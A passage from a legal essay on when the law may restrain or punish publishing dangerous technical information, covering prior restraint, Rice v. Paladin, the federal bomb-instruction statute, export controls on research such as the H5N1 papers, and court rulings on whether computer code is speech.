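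The full safeguards do not apply to every permit. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for permits to hold large events in a city's parks, because officials did not judge what anyone planned to say. It still required clear standards and a chance to go to court. A licence that depends on whether a paper's contents are dangerous looks much more like film censorship. If the scheme licensed AI models instead, a court would first face the question of whether a model is speech.

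### Obeying an order that may be invalid

Freedman broke the licensing law, challenged it at his trial and won. A publisher who disobeys a judge's order usually cannot do the same, because the collateral bar rule prevents a person charged with contempt from arguing that the order was unconstitutional. The publisher is expected to obey the order and appeal it.

The leading case is *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967). In April 1963 an Alabama judge forbade Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders to march without a permit. They thought the order was unconstitutional and marched over the Easter weekend without asking a court to lift it. The Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions by five votes to four, despite serious doubts about the permit law behind the order. Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham*, the Court reversed another leader's conviction for marching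 without a permit that Good Friday. He won because he was charged with violating the permit law, not the judge's order.

The rule exists because court orders would mean little if people could decide for themselves which ones to obey. But delay can do a publisher lasting harm, since a story may be worthless by the time an appeal succeeds. In *United States v. Dickinson* (1972), two Louisiana reporters had described a hearing held in open court, against the judge's order. The Fifth Circuit agreed that the order was unconstitutional but held that this did not excuse them for disobeying it. Each eventually had to pay a $300 fine.

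*Walker* left room for exceptions if an order is "transparently invalid", or if the courts delay or frustrate an attempt to challenge it. The First Circuit applied the first exception to *The Providence Journal*. The FBI had illegally bugged a reputed organised crime boss in the 1960s and, after he died, released records of the surveillance to the newspaper under the Freedom of Information Act. His son sued, and in November 1985 a judge temporarily forbade publication. The newspaper published the next day. The judge fined it $100,000 and gave its executive editor a suspended prison sentence.

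An appeals panel overturned the contempt finding because the order was plainly unconstitutional. In 1987 the full court let that result stand but added a condition for future cases. Even if an order is transparently invalid, the publisher must make a good-faith effort to get emergency relief from an appeals court, and may publish only if it cannot get a hearing or a decision in time. The rule applies in Massachusetts, so it covered the students with the transit cards, who received their order on a Saturday and were due to speak on Sunday. To speak and avoid punishment, they would have had to ask an appeals court for relief that weekend and later convince a judge that the order was transparently invalid.

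## When publishing instructions can be punished afterwards

A publisher who is under no court order can print first and raise the First Amendment as a defence later. After publication, the government no longer faces the heavy presumption against prior restraints. It also may not have to predict what readers will do, because the jury may know by the time of a trial whether anyone used the instructions. But prosecutors must prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, and the Constitution limits the crimes they can charge. For technical instructions, the outcome depends largely on what the publisher wanted readers to do and whether the publisher knew who they were.

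### Why incitement fits badly

In 1964 Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, said at a filmed rally that his group might have to take "revengeance" on the government. The state convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), holding that a state may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if they intend to incite imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The test is hard to meet. In 1973 the Court protected an anti-war protester who had shouted about taking the street "later", because he had not urged anyone in particular to act or called for action at a definite time.

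The *Brandenburg* test suits a speaker who stirs up a crowd. A manual need not urge anyone to do anything, and a reader who has already decided to commit a crime may spend months preparing for it. If the test governed manuals, it would protect nearly all of them, even one whose author hoped for murders, because the crimes would seldom be imminent.

The Department of Justice (1997) argued in a report to Congress on bomb-making information that the test should not apply to people who supply instructions to help someone commit a crime. Advocacy gets strong protection because it is often political and its danger is usually remote. The department thought these reasons rarely applied to someone who shows a particular criminal what to do. A person who teaches a friend in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April has helped with the fraud, even though the crime is six months away.

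Courts have disagreed about when publishing instructions can be punished. *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 law review article by Eugene Volokh, lists several federal appeals rulings that denied protection to speech intended to help with tax evasion, illegal immigration, drug-making or contract killing. But two others applied the *Brandenburg* incitement test to advice on tax evasion and gang activity.

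In the gang case, Arizona convicted Jerry McCoy, a former gang member, for advising gang members on how to run their organisation. Two federal courts overturned the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the state's appeal in *Stewart v. McCoy* (2002). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Stewart v. McCoy* recounts that Justice Stevens wrote separately that planning crimes over a long period could create a significant public danger. He doubted that the imminence requirement should cover "some speech that performs a teaching function", and noted that the Court had never decided how far the First Amendment protects instruction. No other justice joined him, so the question remained open.

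### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry killed three people in Maryland. The man who hired him was the ex-husband of one victim and the father of another. Perry hoped to become a professional contract killer, according to *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), and had prepared using a 130-page book called *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*. He ordered it by post from its publisher, Paladin, and followed its advice on choosing and altering a gun, killing at close range and hiding the evidence.

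The victims' relatives sued Paladin for damages, arguing that it had aided and abetted the murders. Paladin asked the judge to dismiss the claim without a trial. For that request, it agreed to a list of facts, called a stipulation. Paladin had not known what Perry was planning, and its only contact with him had been to sell him two books. But it had marketed *Hit Man* to criminals as well as to crime writers, police officers and people who enjoy reading about crime. It also agreed that it "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire. If Paladin had won on those facts, its motives would no longer have mattered.

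Paladin won at first. The trial judge found the book "morally repugnant" but ruled that it was not incitement, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The book contained no call to kill immediately, and Perry had owned it for a year before the murders.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit reversed that ruling. It held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who gives detailed instructions with the specific purpose of helping readers commit crimes. Courts have likewise never treated a lookout's warning to burglars as protected speech. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the judges held that Paladin could be liable even though it had sold its advice to the general public. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in April 1998. Paladin settled the following year, before any trial, and took the book off the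 market.

The stipulation limits how far *Rice* can help the next plaintiff. The court did not have to decide whether Paladin really wanted people to commit murder, because Paladin had conceded it for the sake of argument. Volokh doubts the concession was true. He thinks the publisher wanted to make money and would have preferred that nobody act on the book, if only to avoid legal trouble. A plaintiff may find it hard to win against a publisher who contests the point. But the Fourth Circuit also thought a jury could infer the purpose from the book's contents and marketing, so refusing to make Paladin's concession is not enough to protect a publisher.

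### The bomb-making statute

Congress began work on a criminal law against bomb-making instructions before *Rice*. Hours after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted directions online for building the same type of bomb. That June the Senate unanimously approved an amendment by Senator Dianne Feinstein that would have made it a crime to distribute such information if the distributor "intends or knows" that someone will probably use it for a crime. House and Senate negotiators replaced it with an order for the Justice Department to study the problem.

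The Department of Justice found that bomb-making instructions were widely available. The Library of Congress held at least 50 works largely devoted to explosives and similar weapons, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Investigators of at least 30 bombings between 1985 and mid-1996 had recovered instructions that suspects had downloaded. Mainstream publications also contained usable details, and a suspect in a Kansas bombing admitted building his bombs from those in a *Reader's Digest* article about a murdered judge. But the department had no figures on how much such material had contributed to the rise in bombings.

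Existing crimes left gaps. Conspiracy requires an agreement with someone else to commit the crime. Aiding and abetting under federal law requires that the helper want the crime to succeed and that somebody then commit it. A 1960s statute punishes teaching people to make or use weapons for a "civil disorder", but that term means violence by a group of at least three people, so the statute does not cover training a lone bomber.

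The department supported a new law but thought Feinstein's wording was dangerously broad. Any encyclopedia publisher knows that some reader may misuse an entry on explosives. So the department proposed a narrower text, and in 1999 Congress passed a version of it, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), the statute covers people who give others instructions for making or using explosives, weapons of mass destruction or other destructive devices, whether in person or through a publication. Prosecutors must also prove one of two states of mind:

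1. The defendant intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence.
2. The defendant gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The second condition covers a bookseller who doesn't want anyone hurt but serves a customer who has announced a bombing. In the department's view, the bookseller must turn that customer away but may keep selling the book to everyone else. The condition applies only if the seller knows what the customer intends at the time of the sale. If prosecutors instead had to prove that the seller knew a bombing would follow, they would need to show that the seller was nearly certain it would happen.

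The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, and a defendant can be guilty even if nobody builds a bomb. Merely owning a manual is not an offence under this statute, but British terrorism law can punish people for collecting such manuals.

### Prosecutions

Sherman Austin, who ran an anarchist website in California, agreed in 2002 to plead guilty to distributing bomb-making information with criminal intent. He received a year in prison. David Touretzky, a computer scientist, then put the same guide on his own website. Touretzky despised Austin's politics and said he wanted the public to judge the prosecution for itself. On Volokh's reading, the statute does not apply to someone who republishes instructions for that reason, so the guide could lawfully stay on Touretzky's site.

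Rodney Coronado's case shows how hard it can be to prove intent when someone speaks to a general audience. Coronado, an environmental activist with a conviction for arson, gave a public talk in San Diego in 2003. A listener asked how he had made his fire bombs, and he explained. Prosecutors charged him in 2006, but the jury could not agree on a verdict. He later pleaded guilty rather than face further prosecution and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

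More recent defendants have tended to give the government better evidence. Jarrett Smith, a soldier in Kansas, pleaded guilty in 2020 after discussing bomb-making online with an undercover FBI agent. In November 2025 Michail Chkhikvishvili, the Georgian leader of a neo-Nazi group, pleaded guilty in New York to soliciting hate crimes and distributing instructions for making bombs and ricin, a poison. He had also been writing to an undercover agent, whom he urged to attack Jewish people and members of other minorities. The intent condition probably suits such operations best, because an undercover agent has no real plan for the sender to know about.

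### Whether it helps that the information is public

Section 842(p) makes no exception for information that is already public. The Department of Justice expected the Constitution to require one for publishers with no criminal purpose, since the *Daily Mail* line of cases allows punishment only when it serves an interest of the highest order. Punishing one publisher would do little good if readers could get the same facts from a library, and the department did not expect Congress to also ban the encyclopedias and government manuals that contain them.

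A person who deliberately helps a known criminal has no such defence. In the department's example, an architecture professor may give students the blueprint of a bank, but someone who gives it to robbers to help them is an accomplice to the robbery, even if the blueprint came from a textbook or city hall.

The law is less clear when a publisher wants unknown readers to commit crimes using information they could easily find elsewhere. The department thought the government could punish this but admitted that few cases addressed the question. It relied mainly on *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court denied protection to a former CIA officer who had published the names of secret agents. The Court stressed his declared purpose of obstructing intelligence work. But the case was about whether the government could revoke his passport, and the Court did not consider whether he would have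 been protected if the names had already been public.

### Speech that is part of a crime

The Supreme Court has long held that the First Amendment does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime, such as a bribe offer or an order to a hired killer. It applied this rule in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen had persuaded hundreds of noncitizens to pay him for a route to citizenship that did not exist. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing noncitizens to live in the country unlawfully. The Ninth Circuit struck the law down because "encourage", in its everyday sense, would cover much innocent conversation.

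The Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two. Justice Barrett read "encourages or induces" in its specialised criminal-law sense, so the law covered only the "purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law" (quoted by First Amendment Watch). On that reading, the law did not threaten enough protected speech to be invalid. The Court left open whether the government may make it a crime to solicit or facilitate a civil violation, according to the ACLU's *United States v. Helaman Hansen*.

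*Hansen* strengthens the government's case against someone who sends bomb instructions to help with a particular attack. It is less useful against an author who publishes a manual hoping that some stranger will eventually kill someone, because that author may have no specific act in mind. The Fourth Circuit allowed liability for that kind of publication in *Rice*, but the Supreme Court has not said whether it agrees.

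### Information with both lawful and criminal uses

Volokh thinks courts focus too much on the publisher's purpose. He points out that much ordinary speech makes crime easier, including chemistry textbooks, detective novels, reports of software flaws and newspaper stories that name a witness. Most of it is dual-use, meaning that the same words help lawful and criminal readers, and the publisher can't tell those readers apart. The details that help a criminal may also be needed to persuade everyone else. For instance, a critic who says criminals can easily defeat a fingerprint scanner will convince few people without explaining how.

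A ban on publishing anything the publisher knows will help some criminals would cover textbooks and newspapers. A ban on publishing with the purpose of helping criminals is narrower, but Volokh thinks it singles out the wrong people. Most publishers of dangerous material want money or attention, or want to protest censorship, and their instructions are just as useful to a criminal as those of someone who hopes for violence. Purpose is also hard to prove, so jurors may have to guess.

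Volokh would allow punishment for speech that substantially helps crime in only three situations:

1. The speaker tells a few people whom the speaker knows to be likely to use the information for a crime.
2. The information has almost no lawful use, as with other people's passwords.
3. The information could help cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack that kills tens of thousands of people.

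Volokh is confident only about the first. The third would cover some valuable science, and he mentions a 2001 paper on how to make a mousepox virus that vaccines do not stop. The paper advanced research and warned governments of a danger, but it also suggested how someone might make a smallpox virus with the same property. He would not ask judges to estimate how likely an attack with such a virus is, because he thinks they could not do so reliably. This is a serious weakness, because Judge Warren also gave little weight to probability in the case against *The Progressive*, and Volokh doubts that the article in that case endangered national security.

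The best reply to Volokh is in the Justice Department's report, which came out eight years before his article. Juries decide defendants' intent in many kinds of criminal trial, and the high standard of proof protects authors whose motives are unclear. A purpose test would protect a virologist who publishes to warn people, while Volokh's third exception could make her a criminal. Yet he would protect someone who posts ordinary bomb instructions to the public in the hope that strangers will use them, which section 842(p) was partly meant to punish.

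The reply is convincing about who deserves punishment, but the purpose test does much less to keep instructions out of criminals' hands, as Touretzky's copy of the bomb guide shows. *Hit Man* became easier to find after the lawsuit because opponents of censorship put free copies online. Congress has adopted the purpose test for bomb-making information, so prosecutors can punish some of the people who spread it, but the information remains available.

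### What separates a manual from a textbook

In 1918 a trade association of explosives makers published *Clearing Land of Rocks for Agricultural and Other Purposes*. The Justice Department found it in the Library of Congress and judged it to be as useful to a bomber as books written for bombers. Prosecuting anyone for publishing it would be difficult, because farmers had an obvious lawful use for it and nothing suggested that its authors wanted anyone hurt.

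Intent matters most. A jury may look for it in the text itself, in advertisements aimed at criminals, or in a business that makes money only if readers break the law. Whether the information has lawful uses is also evidence of intent, because a publisher will struggle to explain why it printed something almost nobody could use innocently. But Paladin's list of customers shows that a publisher can nearly always name some innocent readers, and a jury then has to decide whether to believe the book was for them.

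How much a publication helps a criminal depends partly on how detailed it is. Most people know that cyanide is poisonous, so a novelist who mentions it doesn't help a murderer. Tested, step-by-step directions save a criminal work, particularly if no other source has them. But detail alone does not make a book criminal, because engineers and chemists need precise instructions too.

Sharing even harmless-looking material can be punished if the person sharing it knows that the recipient plans to use it in a crime. A chemistry professor can legally publish a chapter on explosives and teach it every year. But if a student tells her that he plans to bomb a federal courthouse and asks for a copy of the chapter, she commits a crime by giving it to him, even though he could have borrowed the book from the library.

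## When publishing needs an export licence

Export law can hold up a publication even if the author never promised secrecy and doesn't want anyone to commit a crime. Governments wrote export rules mainly for weapons, machines and materials, but the rules also cover the knowledge needed to make or use them. In 2012 the Dutch government used such a rule to make the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for a licence before he published a paper on bird flu.

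The United States has two main export control systems. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover dual-use goods, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and related technical data.

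### How information is exported

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, any transmission out of the United States is an export, including emailing a design to a colleague in Paris. Giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is also an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the rules treat the information as if it had been sent to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a conversation with an Indian citizen in a Boston laboratory can be an export to India. Foreigners with permanent residence in the United States don't count as foreign persons, and the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code.

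A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, which happens when people exchange it in speech or writing, or when a foreign person's inspection reveals it. A visitor who walks past a machine and learns nothing about how it works has received no technology. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look, or the mere possibility of access, is not necessarily a release, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on a June 2026 order that barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models.

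Whether technology subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. A public web page can reach any country, so its author cannot avoid the strictest rules by choosing readers. Authors can usually post technical work without a licence only because the EAR exclude most published information.

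### The published exclusion

*§ 734.7 Published*, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats unclassified technology or software as "published", and therefore outside the EAR, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Examples include open libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, conferences open to the interested public, and public websites. A publisher may charge for the information, but a report that readers must promise to keep confidential does not qualify.

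This test is much easier to meet than the official-disclosure rule for former CIA officers, because no official has to release anything. It also doesn't matter how many people have read the material. But the exclusion covers only unclassified technology, so a leaked classified report does not qualify.

Under the EAR, the first publisher usually needs no licence, even though "has been made available" could be read as protecting only people who repeat what is already public. The definition includes a manuscript that an author sends to editors, reviewers or conference organisers, in the United States or abroad, intending to make it public if they accept it. Commerce's older guidance also treated technology as outside the rules if the transaction itself would make it public.

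Other obligations still apply. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) gave the example of a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. Publishing without clearance would not bring the paper under the EAR, but the scientist might face penalties under other laws.

Two kinds of file get less protection. The first is encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Posting it on a website accessible from abroad counts as an export unless the publisher takes precautions against unauthorised downloads. Publication alone does not end the controls, but since 2021 most public encryption source code has automatically met the further conditions for ending them. If the code uses non-standard cryptography, the publisher must email its web address, or a copy, to BIS and the National Security Agency.

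A printed book of encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk is. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger challenged the controls on electronic code in the 1990s, arguing that code is speech.

The second exception covers files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use to make a gun, or the frame or receiver that houses its firing mechanism. These files remain under the EAR even after someone posts them online and many people have copies.

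### Fundamental research

The EAR also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, so a university team can discuss unfinished work with foreign students. BIS defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Research with a practical purpose can qualify.

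Research keeps the exclusion if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential data or briefly delays publication to protect a patent. If the sponsor can veto publication, the results do not qualify for the exclusion until the veto ends. Researchers who volunteer for a government review keep the exclusion if they release the work in line with the outcome.

Under this rule, if scientists decide to restrict part of their results, that part can become subject to the EAR. They might then need a licence to show it to a trusted colleague abroad, even though they could have published it without a licence.

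The American approach to restricting research grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s. In August 1982 authors withdrew about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego after the Defense Department warned that presenting them might break export rules. Three years later President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), under which the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify the work.

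George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the policy in November 2001, but it protects authors less than many people assume. It is a presidential directive, so a later president can revoke it, and it makes an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes", such as the Atomic Energy Act. In practice, the directive is mainly useful because it discourages officials from creating a category of research that is too sensitive to publish but not sensitive enough to classify.

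### The circular rule for arms data

The ITAR exclude technical data in the "public domain", which they define as published information that is generally available to the public through listed channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents, conferences in the United States, and fundamental research at accredited American universities. The list does not mention the internet, and public release in any other form counts only "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency".

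Suppose an engineer works out how to improve a missile part and wants to post the method online. Data already in the public domain need no licence, but her method is still unpublished. If she needs approval to publish it, the public-domain exclusion never helps the first person to publish something. If she doesn't, anyone can end the controls on data by posting them.

The government has taken both positions. An early version of the regulations made anyone who wanted to publish responsible for getting approval. In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that this was an unconstitutional prior restraint when applied to private scientists' work on cryptography. The State Department removed the passage in 1984. But in 2015 it proposed a rule under which data released without authorisation would not be in the public domain,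 and said this stated the existing requirement more clearly. It never adopted the proposal, so the ambiguity remains.

The narrower reading of the government's power is probably safer constitutionally. If authors need approval to publish, officials decide what may appear based on its content, as Maryland's film censors did in *Freedman*. The Supreme Court required a prompt decision by a judge in that case, but the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, bars courts from reviewing the government's decision to put an item on the list of controlled arms.

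The Ninth Circuit reduced the conflict between export controls and free speech in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), which concerned a company that had sent missile-related know-how to France. The court read the law to cover only data significantly and directly related to listed arms. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient wanted it for the prohibited use. This reading helps a general engineering paper more than a missile manual.

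The clearest convictions involve people who shared restricted data privately. John Reece Roth, a physicist at the University of Tennessee, worked on drone technology under an Air Force contract that restricted access by foreigners. He gave Chinese and Iranian graduate students access to the project's technical data. A jury convicted him in 2008, he received a four-year prison sentence, and an appeals court upheld the conviction. Roth could not rely on the exclusion for published information, and the contract had taken the work outside ordinary university research.

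### Penalties and the sanctions exemption

A person who wilfully violates either set of regulations can be imprisoned for up to 20 years and fined up to $1 million for each violation. The maximum prison term is twice that under section 793(e) of the Espionage Act. The government can also impose large civil fines without proving that the violation was wilful, so a university's lawyers have good reason to be careful when a case is unclear.

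Sanctions are a separate system. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can forbid Americans to do business with a foreign country or its citizens. Congress limited that power in 1988 with the Berman Amendment, which protects the import and export of "informational materials". In 1994 Congress extended the protection to information in any format. An American publisher can therefore sell a physics book in Iran despite the embargo.

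The Treasury, which runs most sanctions, has read the exemption as covering only finished works. In 2003 it told the IEEE, an engineering society, that editing papers by Iranian authors would need a licence. After publishers and authors sued in 2004, the Treasury issued a general licence that allowed most of this work.

The exemption also does not cover information that certain export controls or the espionage laws already restrict. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the EAR now rest on a different statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which has no such amendment. An author whom Commerce accuses of an unlicensed export would have to rely on the published exclusion or the First Amendment.

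### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each produced a modified flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted a paper to *Science*, an American journal. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

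The US National Institutes of Health, which had funded Fouchier's work, sought advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the methods, because it feared that terrorists or amateurs might use them. The board could not enforce this recommendation.

The editors of both journals worried about keeping the details from flu researchers who needed them. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 recommended full publication. Charatsis recounts in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that they liked the idea of giving the details only to people with a legitimate need, but nobody had a system for doing so. In March the American board considered revised papers and changed its mind, supporting publication of Fouchier's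 by 12 votes to 6.

The American government never used export controls against either paper, but Dutch officials did, apparently because they saw no alternative. According to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva, on the website of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), the Dutch thought the export licence was the only instrument they had. A 2009 European Union regulation required a licence to send listed dual-use technology outside the EU, and its list included highly pathogenic bird flu viruses.

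Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face six years in prison, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. On 23 April 2012 the government brought 30 experts together in The Hague, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of both journals. The meeting was meant to inform the government's decision, not to make recommendations, according to *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, Agriculture and Innovation. Fouchier applied for a licence the next day, under protest, and received one without conditions three days later. *Science* published the paper in June.

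### The Dutch court rulings

Erasmus then went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The EU regulation exempted information "in the public domain", meaning technology already available without restrictions on its further dissemination. It also exempted "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exemptions.

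Fouchier argued that his methods had been in print since 2000 and that his team had only applied public knowledge systematically. The government replied that familiar methods can produce new results, and that *Science* would hardly have accepted the paper if its results were not new. In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. It held that the team's steps and choices had led to entirely new outcomes, so the findings were not in the public domain.

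The court was right on this point, and it did not have to treat a compilation of public facts as new, because Fouchier's experiment had produced a finding that was not in any public source. Warren believed the same of Morland's third concept. But the court's reasoning applies to almost any research paper, since journal editors want new results. If novelty takes a paper out of the public domain, the public-domain exemption can't protect the first publication of a discovery, and scientists must depend on the exemption for basic research.

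The court read that exemption narrowly too. Fouchier said he wanted to understand how flu spreads among mammals. The government accepted that this overall aim might be fundamental but argued that the individual experiments had practical objectives. The judges held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal", as CIDRAP News put it in *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013), and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic. The court feared that letting them decide would undermine a UN Security Council resolution requiring states to stop the spread of biological weapons, according to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017).

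This is the weaker part of the ruling. Most experiments have a practical goal when viewed step by step, because the researcher is trying to make something happen. Fouchier weakened his case by sometimes describing the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. That would have mattered less under the American definition, which covers applied research and depends on whether the researchers were free to publish.

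The licence requirement also fitted publishing badly. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone wrote about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. Fouchier pointed out that H7N9, another bird flu strain, was not on the list, though it had killed 43 people that year. A licence also normally names a recipient, but a journal article is meant for anyone. Enemark proposes a permit to send sensitive findings only to named researchers, which would give governments an option between full publication and none. That could work while few people have the details, but each recipient could leak them.

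In 2015 the appeals court in Amsterdam set the Haarlem judgment aside without deciding whether either exemption applied. Fouchier had asked for a licence and received one without conditions, so winning could not improve his position, and the lower court should never have heard the case. The Dutch government still regarded its approach as vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, was more cautious in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He thought the general view was that scientists must still apply, and that anyone who objected should go to court first.

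That leaves a scientist with poor choices. Getting a licence ends the legal challenge, publishing without one risks prosecution, and suing first could delay the paper for years. Van der Bruggen also noted that an author who published in a Dutch journal should, formally, not need a licence, even though readers around the world might have the article within minutes. As far as he knew, neither court had addressed this.

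The exclusion for published information covers only what is already public, so export licensing matters mainly before first publication. The Dutch government had its chance to stop Fouchier's paper in the spring of 2012, while the details were still unpublished. Once *Science* printed them in June, they were in the public domain as the regulation defines it, and anyone in Rotterdam could send the article abroad without a licence.

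## When the publication is a file that a machine can run

To repeat Ron Fouchier's bird flu experiment, a reader needed a laboratory, ferrets and years of training as well as his paper. But someone who downloads a program for unlocking DVDs can run it without understanding the code. Most American appeals courts that have considered the question treat published code as speech, but they let governments restrict it more easily than an article on the same subject because of what the code can do. In February 2026 one appeals court went further and held that the First Amendment does not cover some code at all.

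In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit distinguished code from prose. A blueprint or a recipe produces nothing until a person understands it, decides to use it and does the work, while a computer can carry out a program's instructions at once. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the same court considered software that gave currency traders signals to buy and sell. The seller advertised it as a system to follow without second-guessing. The court did not treat the signals as speech, even though people carried out the trades, because customers were supposed to follow them without thinking.

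### Encryption code on paper and on disk

In the early 1990s the US government controlled exports of encryption software under the same rules as weapons. In 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code for several encryption programs printed in the back. Officials replied that the book was in the public domain and he could export it freely. He then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and they told him it needed a licence.

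Karn sued and lost in 1996. The trial judge assumed that the First Amendment covered the code on the disk, which included comments for human readers. But he doubted that it would cover code without comments, a point Judge Michael Shipp noted in a later case about gun files.

The best reason for treating the disk differently is that a reader must type or scan the printed code, and correct the mistakes, before a computer can run it, but this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The makers of PGP, a popular encryption program, published its source code in books so that it could be exported legally. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages and rebuilt the program.

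Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he devised an encryption method called Snuffle and began his challenge to the rules. He wanted to publish a paper on the method along with its source code, and officials told him he needed a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges ruled for him. They held that source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression, because they write it for other people to read, to state ideas precisely and to check one another's work. The judges did not rule on object code because they had no evidence that anyone used it to express ideas.

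The majority struck down the licensing rules because they restricted expression without the safeguards from *Freedman*, such as a firm deadline and prompt review by a judge. The dissenting judge called encryption source code a building tool. He accepted that academics share it to show what they have built, but thought its ultimate purpose was to scramble messages.

The *Bernstein* opinion is not binding, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case with a larger group of judges. The government relaxed its rules a few months later, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers still cite the opinion for its reasoning, but a trial judge in California is free to disagree with it.

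Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. Commerce officials let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but said he would need a licence for an electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

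The Sixth Circuit thought judges should consider the code's function at the next stage, when they decide whether the government has good enough reasons for the restriction, and it chose intermediate scrutiny for that stage. It sent the case back to the trial judge without striking down the export rules, which the government had just amended. *Junger* still binds the federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

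### A DVD program that was already everywhere

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids offering technology to the public if it is designed mainly to defeat copy protection. Eight film studios sued Eric Corley, who published *2600*, a magazine for hackers, under the act. In November 1999 his website had posted DeCSS, the DVD program that Andrew Bunner also posted, with an article about it. In January 2000 Judge Lewis Kaplan in New York ordered Corley to take the program down. He did, but his site kept linking to other sites that offered it. After a trial, Kaplan permanently barred him from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to it.

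Corley argued that an order was pointless because the program was already all over the internet. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but he granted the order for two reasons. If copies elsewhere were a defence, anyone expecting a lawsuit would have a reason to urge others to spread the material first. He also reasoned that someone who threatens to burn a pasture is not excused because a wildfire is heading towards it.

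The Second Circuit upheld the order. It agreed with Corley that code is speech, even object code, since some programmers can read it. But it held that Congress had restricted DeCSS because it could unlock a disc, not because of any information a reader could get from it. The court therefore considered the restriction content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Under that test, the government does not have to choose the least restrictive method or show that its law will solve the whole problem.

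The California order against Bunner failed because it rested on trade secret law, and wide copying can end a secret. The copyright act instead forbids people to offer a tool, and the tool still works after everyone has a copy. Kaplan's comparison with the pasture explains why Corley should not benefit from other people's copying, but DeCSS remained easy to find, and the comparison does not show that the order protected any films.

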